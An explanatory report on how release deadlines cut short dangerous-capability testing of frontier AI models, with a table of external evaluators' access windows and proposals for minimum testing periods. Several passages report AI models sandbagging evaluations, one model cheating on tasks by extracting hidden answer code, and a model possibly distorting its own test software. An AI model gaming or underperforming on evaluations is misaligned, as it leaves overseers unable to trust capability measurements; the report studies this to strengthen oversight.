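# Organizational safeguards against deadline pressure on AI capability evaluations

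## What is a capability evaluation, and how does a deadline weaken it?

A capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before releasing a new one, and some now also run them during training. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what protections. Thorough testing can take weeks of skilled work, and a company with a launch date may not have that long. Organizational safeguards against deadline pressure are rules and reporting lines that prevent the launch date from determining how much testing a model gets.

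### What the tests decide

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing models and deciding on safeguards and release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards.

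OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI still applied the Critical threshold in September.

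A score just over the line instead of just under it can therefore mean more work and a later launch. If the model scores below the line, the developer can argue that it is safe to release because tests show that it lacks the dangerous capability. This inability argument is one kind of safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries.

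*Safety Cases* (2024) gives the standard form of the argument. A red team, a group that plays the part of attackers, works out how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies, and shows that the model fails them even after further training on the tasks. The argument assumes that the extra training brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model stays incapable as people modify it after release, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real users are. Whether the first and third assumptions hold depends heavily on how hard the testers tried.

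OpenAI relied on an argument of this type in April 2025. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company leaders who review test results and recommend whether to release a model, determined that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any of the three areas. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that such arguments would eventually stop working because improving models would cross the thresholds. That has partly happened in cybersecurity, but OpenAI now makes the same type of argument about a higher threshold. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, which is still a claim about what the model cannot do.

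### One evaluation, step by step

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its model Astra while it assessed the model in the summer of 2026, which makes it fairly easy to see what a tighter schedule would have cut.

A capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause severe harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual next steps. Evaluators identify weaker abilities that would appear before the dangerous ones, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer stops until precautions are in place. This method relies on the weaker abilities appearing long enough before the dangerous ones for somebody to notice. A short schedule probably harms threat modeling the least, since a developer can write threat models long before a given AI model exists. But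 it removes the chance to revise them when the new model turns out to be good at something nobody expected.

Next, evaluators have to build tests, which become less informative as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already passed almost all of them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track had become harder to measure. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public.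 Under a tight deadline, this kind of work tends not to get done. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed.

The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompting, tools or further training. A safety-trained model may refuse to attempt a cyberattack, so testers use a version that rarely refuses. They also write a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and work through a task in many steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that for one METR paper, getting the scaffolds right for two models took an engineer two to three weeks, and the other models got less attention. A team with one week has to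 reuse an older scaffold or accept a rough one, and readers can't tell from the final score which it did.

Once the tests and the scaffold are ready, the model attempts each task in automated runs, preferably several times, because success varies by chance. Even the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its samples in one cyber study as too small to estimate true success rates precisely. A rushed team runs fewer attempts and stops each one sooner. It may also have to start on an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and never test the final one, which the developer releases. The choice of checkpoint can affect the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and that the newer one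 became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

Expert testing is slower still. Specialists probe the model by hand, and in biology they may run laboratory studies. Expert-led assessments produced some of the strongest evidence about Astra. The model built one chain of attacks that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. Experts with only a few days can try the obvious things. Outside testers sometimes get about that long. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists eight days for one group's work on GPT-5.5.

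Analysts then have to work out what the results mean. When a model fails a task, they read the record of the attempt to see whether the model lacked the ability, refused, or ran into a broken tool. The model may also be sandbagging, which means performing worse in a test than it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers have observed this in experiments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls the doubts that could undermine a safety case "defeaters", and discusses which to resolve first and how to judge confidence when some remain. A short schedule leaves more of these doubts unresolved at release.

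Review is the last stage. At OpenAI, the results go into a Capabilities Report, and the SAG can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or recommend deeper research. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Close to a launch, recommending more research is awkward because it causes the most direct delay. OpenAI said on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced on September 1, after more tests, that the model had reached it. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model with stronger protections. If the company had needed an answer in the first week of August, it would have had only preliminary results and the first expert opinions.

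### Why the error runs one way

Most of these cuts make a model look less capable than it is, so rushed testers tend to clear it. A capable model can fail a hard task because the testers gave it a poor prompt or too little time, but an incapable one will rarely complete a long cyberattack by accident. OpenAI acknowledges this in its framework, which treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

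The best measurements of the effect come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which varied how many tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) each model could use on a cyber task. It then estimated how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model could complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model.

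McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern across up to twelve models and seven sets of tasks. They compare testing a model on a tight budget to testing a human expert "under severe time pressure". Newer models generally gained more from larger budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last.

A short deadline doesn't necessarily mean a small token budget, because a developer with enough computing power can run long attempts at many tasks at once. But the steps within each attempt still have to run in order. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so the last few percentage points take a lot of computing power even without a deadline. The effect varies by subject, and on a set of medical questions every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's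 explanation is that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking or programming.

Haste can also produce false alarms. Contamination inflates scores, and Charnock and colleagues point out that more time helps evaluators catch overestimates as well as underestimates. But people inside the company have more reason to recheck a worrying score, which threatens the launch, than a reassuring one that arrives on schedule.

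### One deadline, several tests

Developers seldom base a decision on a single test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a process in which evaluators estimate the chance that a model can solve each task and combine these estimates into an overall probability. Combining evidence this way is reassuring if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. A deadline gives the tests a shared reason to go wrong, because the same tired engineers prepare them all, perhaps using the same early checkpoint and hastily built scaffold.

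An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model really has a dangerous capability, and that a developer runs three different tests for it. On a normal schedule each test misses the capability 5% of the time. In a rush each misses it 30% of the time, and the developer rushes 20% of its releases. Over many releases, each test misses

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of the time.

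Someone who knew only that figure, and assumed that the misses were independent, would multiply 10% by itself three times and conclude that all three tests miss together in 0.1% of releases. But the rush hits all three at once. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of schedule, the true figure is

0.8 × (5%)³ + 0.2 × (30%)³ = 0.55%,

more than five times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the rushed fifth of releases. If the developer cuts rushed releases from 20% to 5%, the figure falls to about 0.15%.

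Adding a fourth test of the same quality would lower the risk to about 0.16%, so in this example one more test reduces the risk roughly as much as fixing most of the schedule. A developer who assumed the tests were independent would calculate 0.01% and be badly overconfident. Real tests probably share other weaknesses, such as a threat model that overlooks something, and these would persist on any schedule.

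### Five safeguards

Five organizational safeguards protect different steps of an evaluation from the release date:

- A minimum testing period, a fixed shortest time between the start of testing and the use or release of a model, protects the slow steps, chiefly elicitation and expert testing.
- A pre-registered plan, which records before anyone knows the results which tests the developer will run, how, and what counts as crossing a threshold, protects the choice of tests and the analysis.
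- A rule that the developer releases a model only after testing its final checkpoint protects the automated runs, by making sure that they measure the model the public will get.
- Separating evaluators from the teams that ship products protects the judgments inside elicitation, expert testing and analysis from people who answer for the launch date.
- An officer or group with the power to stop a release protects the review, where someone has to be able to say that the evidence is not good enough yet.

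## Have release dates cut testing short?

Release dates have cut testing short at least once, by a developer's own account. In spring 2024, OpenAI fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before a launch date its leaders had set, and a member of the testing team later admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". Most of the other evidence is weaker. It consists of anonymous accounts in newspapers, a few frank passages in developers' documents, and the dates on which outside testers got access to new models.

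### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Later press reports say testing has declined since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Testers had up to six months with that model, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which retells an April 2025 Financial Times article. This roughly fits GPT-4's system card (the document on a model's abilities and tests that a developer publishes at launch), in which OpenAI wrote that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. miclchen, who quotes the passage, points out that OpenAI did not state how long those experts had access.

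Windows Central also repeats one unnamed person's claim that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months of testing. This is the closest thing in the public record to a measurement of what a shorter test would have missed, but it is unclear how far it generalizes. People testing GPT-4 in 2022 probably had to invent many of their methods, and a later team with the right test ready might find the same capabilities on the first day.

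In July 2024, a Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, described how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Three people, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, said members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol in time for a May launch. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The protocol was the original version of the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was its first big trial. OpenAI had invited staff to a party for the product before testing began.

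A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed that the evaluations took one week but said this was enough time to complete them. He had realized in April that the timing would be tight, and had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyze the results would be limited.

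The fallback was sensible because a bad result would no longer have forced OpenAI to delay the launch, so staff had less reason to explain one away. But it did not protect against a dangerous ability that the week's tests missed, and the reviewers, like the testers, were short of time.

Outside red teamers had also tested successive versions of GPT-4o since early March, about ten weeks before the launch, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. Employees had expected the model to pass, and the Post's sources did not point to any dangerous ability that the tests missed. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised that it would allow more time in future.

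Two former employees complained under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the GPT-4o launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, so he presumably had an earlier product in mind, which makes it somewhat less likely that GPT-4o was the only case.

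### Eight sources and "just days"

In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's latest models. The claim came from eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers reportedly had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One person involved in testing o3 called the haste "reckless" and said that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important.

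Many outlets repeated the story, but they were retelling one article and added no new witnesses. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He complained that no law requires companies to tell the public what their models can do, but he gave no figure for testing time.

The easiest claim to check is that OpenAI tested its newer models less thoroughly than it had promised. The company had committed to testing whether people could misuse its models, for example to make biological weapons, which involves training a model further on specialized data. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the report that OpenAI had done this extra training only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI gave a result from such a test for GPT-4o and none for newer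 models. Anyone can verify that gap without trusting an anonymous source, though expense could explain it as well as a deadline could.

In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute that it had shortened testing. The company said that automating some tests had allowed it to cut the time, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The dispute is therefore about whether the tests got worse. Automation reasonably addresses part of that worry, because software can run and grade hundreds of attempts overnight. It helps much less with expert probing or with working out why a model failed a task.

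METR had longer with o3 than the newspaper's account suggests. OpenAI's system card says METR's work on o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days", and METR put it at three weeks. The newspaper's account may also be right, because METR worked on earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI's own staff or other groups could have had only days with later ones. METR still considered its time short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that it had used only simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

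### How long external evaluators have had

External evaluators, which are outside organizations that test a developer's models, have left better-dated records of testing than newspapers have. Besides METR and AISI, the table below includes Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body; and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. Many of the figures come from a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and then spot-checked. The list covers only models for which somebody disclosed how long testing lasted.

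| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI, miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release | miclchen |
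| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week; access began seven days before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
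| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first checkpoint arrived 12 days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | METR (2026) |

These figures do not show a steady decline. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5, and about three weeks with GPT-5, so its time with OpenAI's models grew for a while after the period the Financial Times described. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days. Several of the shortest testing windows in the table are Anthropic's, although the press has written mostly about OpenAI.

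Nearly all of the testing windows are short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch. Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have reached the 20 business days that a European code of practice recommends for most tests. In July 2026 some testers were still complaining that they got days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

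The record has less detail on testing time for the most capable models. METR described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in some detail, including a version without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning, but did not give dates. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 but does not state how long METR had access.

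Developers also have some control over what testers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviews and approves outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR reported that it did not change any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol because of OpenAI's review, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that depended on confidential information. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Testers may therefore complain less in public than in private. But people whose job is testing also have an obvious interest in asking for more time.

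### Admissions in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discusses "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff used the model, through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, analyze the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use this access to distort the measurement of its own abilities. It also warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

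Anthropic judged the risk small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. That reasoning may be a little circular, since some of the evidence presumably came from the same evaluation software. The episode also shows a weakness in OpenAI's argument about automation. Automation saves time, but the test becomes less independent if the model under test does the work.

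According to miclchen, Anthropic also acknowledged that outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround".

Apollo Research's testing of Opus 4.6 is the clearest recorded case of a lack of time changing what testers delivered. Apollo received a first checkpoint on January 24, 2026 and a second on January 26. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5.

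### Does a shorter test have to be a worse one?

Calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing gets done. In mid-2025 METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models that were already public, so it had no launch deadline to meet. It still spent only about one workday on elicitation for each model. Staff time was probably the limit, so a later deadline would not have helped.

METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show what a prepared team can do in a short time. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025 and a newer one on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the newer one was final. On November 12 it heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. METR obtained almost all its published results after the warning, which is better than Charnock and colleagues would lead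 one to expect from a group with less than three weeks. It already had its tasks and main scaffold, so most of the remaining work was running them.

In those two weeks, METR could not complete a clean comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's, and it searched the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging in only 81 attempts. It doubted that either gap mattered much, because the model was far below the danger level. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Even its deliberately aggressive forecast for the next six months stayed below 20 hours, which METR considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. A rough measurement is good enough when the margin is that wide, but the same two weeks would be much less useful for testing a model close to a threshold.

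The terms of access can matter as much as the number of days. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and checked 385 attempts at its longer tasks for cheating. If every attempt had used its full allowance, the total would have been about 12.3 billion tokens. Those runs would take less than a day under a hypothetical cap of 10 million tokens a minute, but more than eight days under a cap of 1 million, which is longer than several of the windows in the table.

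Cost can also limit testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity test would require buying information about undisclosed software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Better information from the developer can make up for some lost time. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2025) that two methods strengthened its evaluation of GPT-5. AI software reviewed the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. Both methods can be quick, but they depend on the developer's cooperation, and METR did not independently verify the similar assurances it received for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

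A longer schedule alone would not solve every problem. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. An extra month would have helped only if METR had used it to build tasks that the model could not cheat on.

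Somebody would have to keep testing after a release date to show that the date had made a test worse. A developer could give the same team another month with the same version of a model after launch, then publish any result that would have changed the release decision. It could also give two equally skilled teams different amounts of time with one model. If the longer tests repeatedly found nothing new, OpenAI's defense of its shorter schedule would look much stronger.

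Neither newspaper reported a comparison of this kind, and the system cards and METR's reports do not contain one. The available evidence only suggests that short testing misses things. Anthropic found that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one automated test, so a team with time for only the standard scaffold would have recorded less than half of what the model could do on that test. The claim about GPT-4's second month of testing also suggests that more time helps, but it comes from one person and lacks a date for each discovery. Developers could supply those dates with little effort by logging the day testers first saw each serious finding and publishing the log with the system card. If testers were still making serious findings in the last days before a launch, the testing probably stopped too soon.

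## Can a minimum testing period protect an evaluation?

A minimum testing period can protect the slow parts of an evaluation, as long as people spend the time testing. Without one, each extra day of testing can delay the launch, so managers have a reason to ask for fewer days. With a 28-day minimum, finishing in a week doesn't bring the launch any closer, and the company loses little beyond the testers' time if they keep testing for another three weeks. After day 28, more testing can delay the launch again, so the usual pressure returns.

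How well a minimum testing period protects an evaluation depends on how long it lasts, what event starts it, what the developer may not do during it, and who can grant exceptions.

### A proposal from November 2026

One fairly complete design comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It applies to internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems before public release, and it would work like this:

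1. A legislature sets a waiting period of X calendar days. X starts at 10 and may later rise to 90.
2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training. For each one it wants to use, it sends an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
3. For the next X days, staff may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. They may also keep training it.
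4. When the X days are over, the developer may put the checkpoint to general internal use.
5. In an emergency, the auditor can let the developer use one named checkpoint early, and only to respond to a specific incident. The legislature or a standards body then confirms or revokes the decision.

The rule covers every model in a family as soon as any checkpoint in that family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period. Weak models are exempt. A developer that wrongly treats a model as exempt would face a penalty, but the proposal doesn't specify how large.

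The hash makes it hard to falsify dates, because changing even one weight produces a different hash. An auditor who can inspect the developer's systems can check that the model in use has completed its waiting period, without holding a copy of the weights. But the hash is not evidence that anyone tested the model.

Under this design, the minimum testing period should probably grow over time, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find. Some appear only when many copies of a model work together, when a model works on one task for a long time, or when it builds up memories. A test of how a model behaves over a month of continuous work takes roughly a month, however many computers the testers have.

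The emergency exception is narrow. An outside auditor, rather than the chief executive, decides whether to waive the wait, so the people who set the launch date don't also decide whether the wait applies. The proposal's example is suitably rare: one model is doing harm, and a newly trained, corrected version might be able to stop it.

### When the clock starts

Testing can begin long before a model is finished, so a rule has to specify which checkpoint starts the testing period. Starting with the first checkpoint delays the developer least, because much of the period passes while training continues, but testers then spend part of it on a weaker model. If the period starts with the final checkpoint, testers spend all of it on the model that people will use, but the developer has to hold the finished model until the period ends.

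In annawang's preferred version, each checkpoint has its own waiting period. This strict rule may discourage developers from fixing small flaws. If testers find a flaw on day 9 of a 10-day wait, fixing it changes the weights, which produces a new hash and starts a new wait.

The proposal mentions a compromise, in which time spent on a "sufficiently similar" checkpoint also counts. That requires a test of similarity, which a hash cannot provide, since the smallest change alters it completely. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, contains a test that might serve. A new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one that the developer has already assessed if:

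- the developer does not foresee any materially different way for it to cause severe harm;
- it scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related ability; and
- the developer knows of no difference, and has no other good reason, to expect materially more risk.

The Code uses this test to decide when a developer can skip outside evaluation. It has a weakness as a test for a waiting rule, because quick benchmarks are the least likely to reveal an ability that takes weeks to elicit. Two checkpoints could score alike and still differ in what an expert could get them to do.

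### What has to wait

A minimum testing period can delay a model's release, its internal deployment or the training of the next model. Delaying only the release is the most familiar option, but it leaves some risks unaddressed. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that before anyone outside the company has access to a model, insiders could misuse it, thieves could steal its weights, and the model itself could act against its developer's wishes. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment.

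Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the Anthropic models that most employees could use with those available to the public. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. Brinton proposes letting developers use only publicly released models for their own AI research. This would close the gap, since any delay to release would delay research too. But researchers would then be waiting for the launch along with the sales staff, so testers could come under even more pressure to finish.

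The strictest option is to block training of the next model, which annawang rejects for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if every submission stopped their training. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause, so the next model might improve more sharply when training resumed.

Some proposals use similar rules mainly to slow AI progress. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses "deployment lags", under which a developer may use only models that have reached a certain age for AI research. One version, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would set that age at nine months. Such a lag also gives testers plenty of time, but its supporters judge it by how much it delays dangerous AI, and it could do well on that measure even if nobody ran a test.

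### The EU's 20 business days

The European code comes closer than any other official document to setting a minimum testing period. Developers who sign it promise to give evaluation teams "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, as appropriate for the risk and the method. The code gives 20 business days or more as an example of a period that suits most risks and most ways of testing for them, though people often describe 20 days as a minimum it sets.

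The obligation is therefore to give adequate time, and the number is an example of what is usually adequate. A developer that allowed ten days could argue that this was enough because its tests were simple or familiar. The looseness looks deliberate, because the same document sets firm deadlines elsewhere. For instance, developers must have their safety framework approved internally at least two weeks before they put a model on the market.

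The Code requires developers to give external evaluators adequate time on the same terms, so the 20-day example applies to them as well. Separately, the Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of how a developer might search for evaluators. A developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without an outside evaluation, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account.

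The passage about time does not tie the 20 days to a particular checkpoint. It counts designing and debugging as part of the work, and a team can do much of that before the final model exists. The developer must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the market, but internal use alone does not necessarily trigger it. During development, the Code requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, and explicitly exempts them from the standards that include having adequate time.

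AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard that miclchen quotes, also uses the figure of twenty business days, but its wording is more cautious. It describes at least that long as "often necessary" when testers assess "substantially novel systems", which suggests that a minor update to a familiar model could need less. The Code is voluntary, although following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. How firmly the EU enforces the Code matters as much as its wording.

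### Anthropic's 14 days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would adopt its own waiting period and delay training its next model. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. Anthropic calls the pledge an experiment, so the company can presumably end it at any time.

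The pledge's 14-day waiting period does not block release or require any testing, and staff may use the model immediately for other work, such as safety research or writing ordinary software. OpenAI could have followed the same rule in 2024 and still launched GPT-4o after one week of tests. These gaps matter less for now at Anthropic, which recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

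The pledge does remove one source of impatience. Capabilities researchers are probably the people inside an AI company who most want a new model on its first day, and for two weeks they cannot use it for their main purpose. If testers get priority access to the model during that time, the evaluation benefits.

Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which did not give the length of the delay. No leading developer appears to have published a fixed wait covering all internal use, as annawang's proposal would require.

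Amodei himself recommends a much longer wait than the pledge's 14 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI among five principles for legislation, and suggests starting with a wait of 60 to 90 days that an expert agency could extend. Häggström, who thinks companies should stop building such systems altogether, criticizes Amodei for not adopting the longer wait unless competitors are guaranteed to do the same. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before a loss of control, the pledge would delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

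Anthropic had already explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) why it avoids some commitments of this kind. It argued that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is stronger against a long wait than a moderate one, because a developer can keep working with its previous model while it waits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks.

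These forecasters see the small delays as a weakness because they want AI progress to slow down a great deal. For someone who mainly wants better tests, the same estimates suggest that the rule has a fairly small downside. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up research, and Lifland says he is highly uncertain about his own. A few weeks might also matter a lot to a company whose nearest rival does not wait.

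The table sets the rules and proposals side by side.

| Rule | Length | What starts the clock | What has to wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Adequate time, with 20 business days as an example | Not fixed | Sale in the EU | Voluntary code |
| Anthropic's pledge | 14 days | End of training | Research to make future models more capable | Adopted as an experiment |
| Amodei's proposal for legislation | 60–90 days at first | Not specified | Research to make future models more capable | Proposal |
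| annawang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the checkpoint's hash | All internal use except safety testing | Proposal |
| Brinton's proposal | No fixed length | Public release ends the wait | The developer's own AI research | Proposal |

### How much a given number of days buys

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model has a hidden dangerous capability, and that testers would need 60 days on average to find it. Suppose also that they work at a constant rate, so that each day brings the same small chance of success for as long as the capability stays hidden. The probability that they have found it after *t* days is then

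1 − e^(−*t*/60).

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the capability | Rule of about that length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | |
| 10 | 15% | annawang's starting value |
| 14 | 21% | Anthropic's pledge |
| 28 | 37% | 20 business days |
| 60 | 63% | Lower end of Amodei's proposal |
| 90 | 78% | Upper end of Amodei's proposal |
| 180 | 95% | |

The 60-day average is invented. It happens to resemble the anonymous claim that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, but nobody has measured a discovery rate for any model. If the true average were 10 days, testers would find about 94% of such capabilities within a 28-day minimum, leaving little reason to wait longer.

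Even so, the curve shows that the early days of testing add the most. Going from 7 days to 28 adds 26 percentage points in three weeks, while going from 28 to 180 adds 58 points but takes five months. The curve never reaches 100%, so there is no obvious stopping point. Somebody has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on how bad the capability would be and how easily the developer could withdraw the model later.

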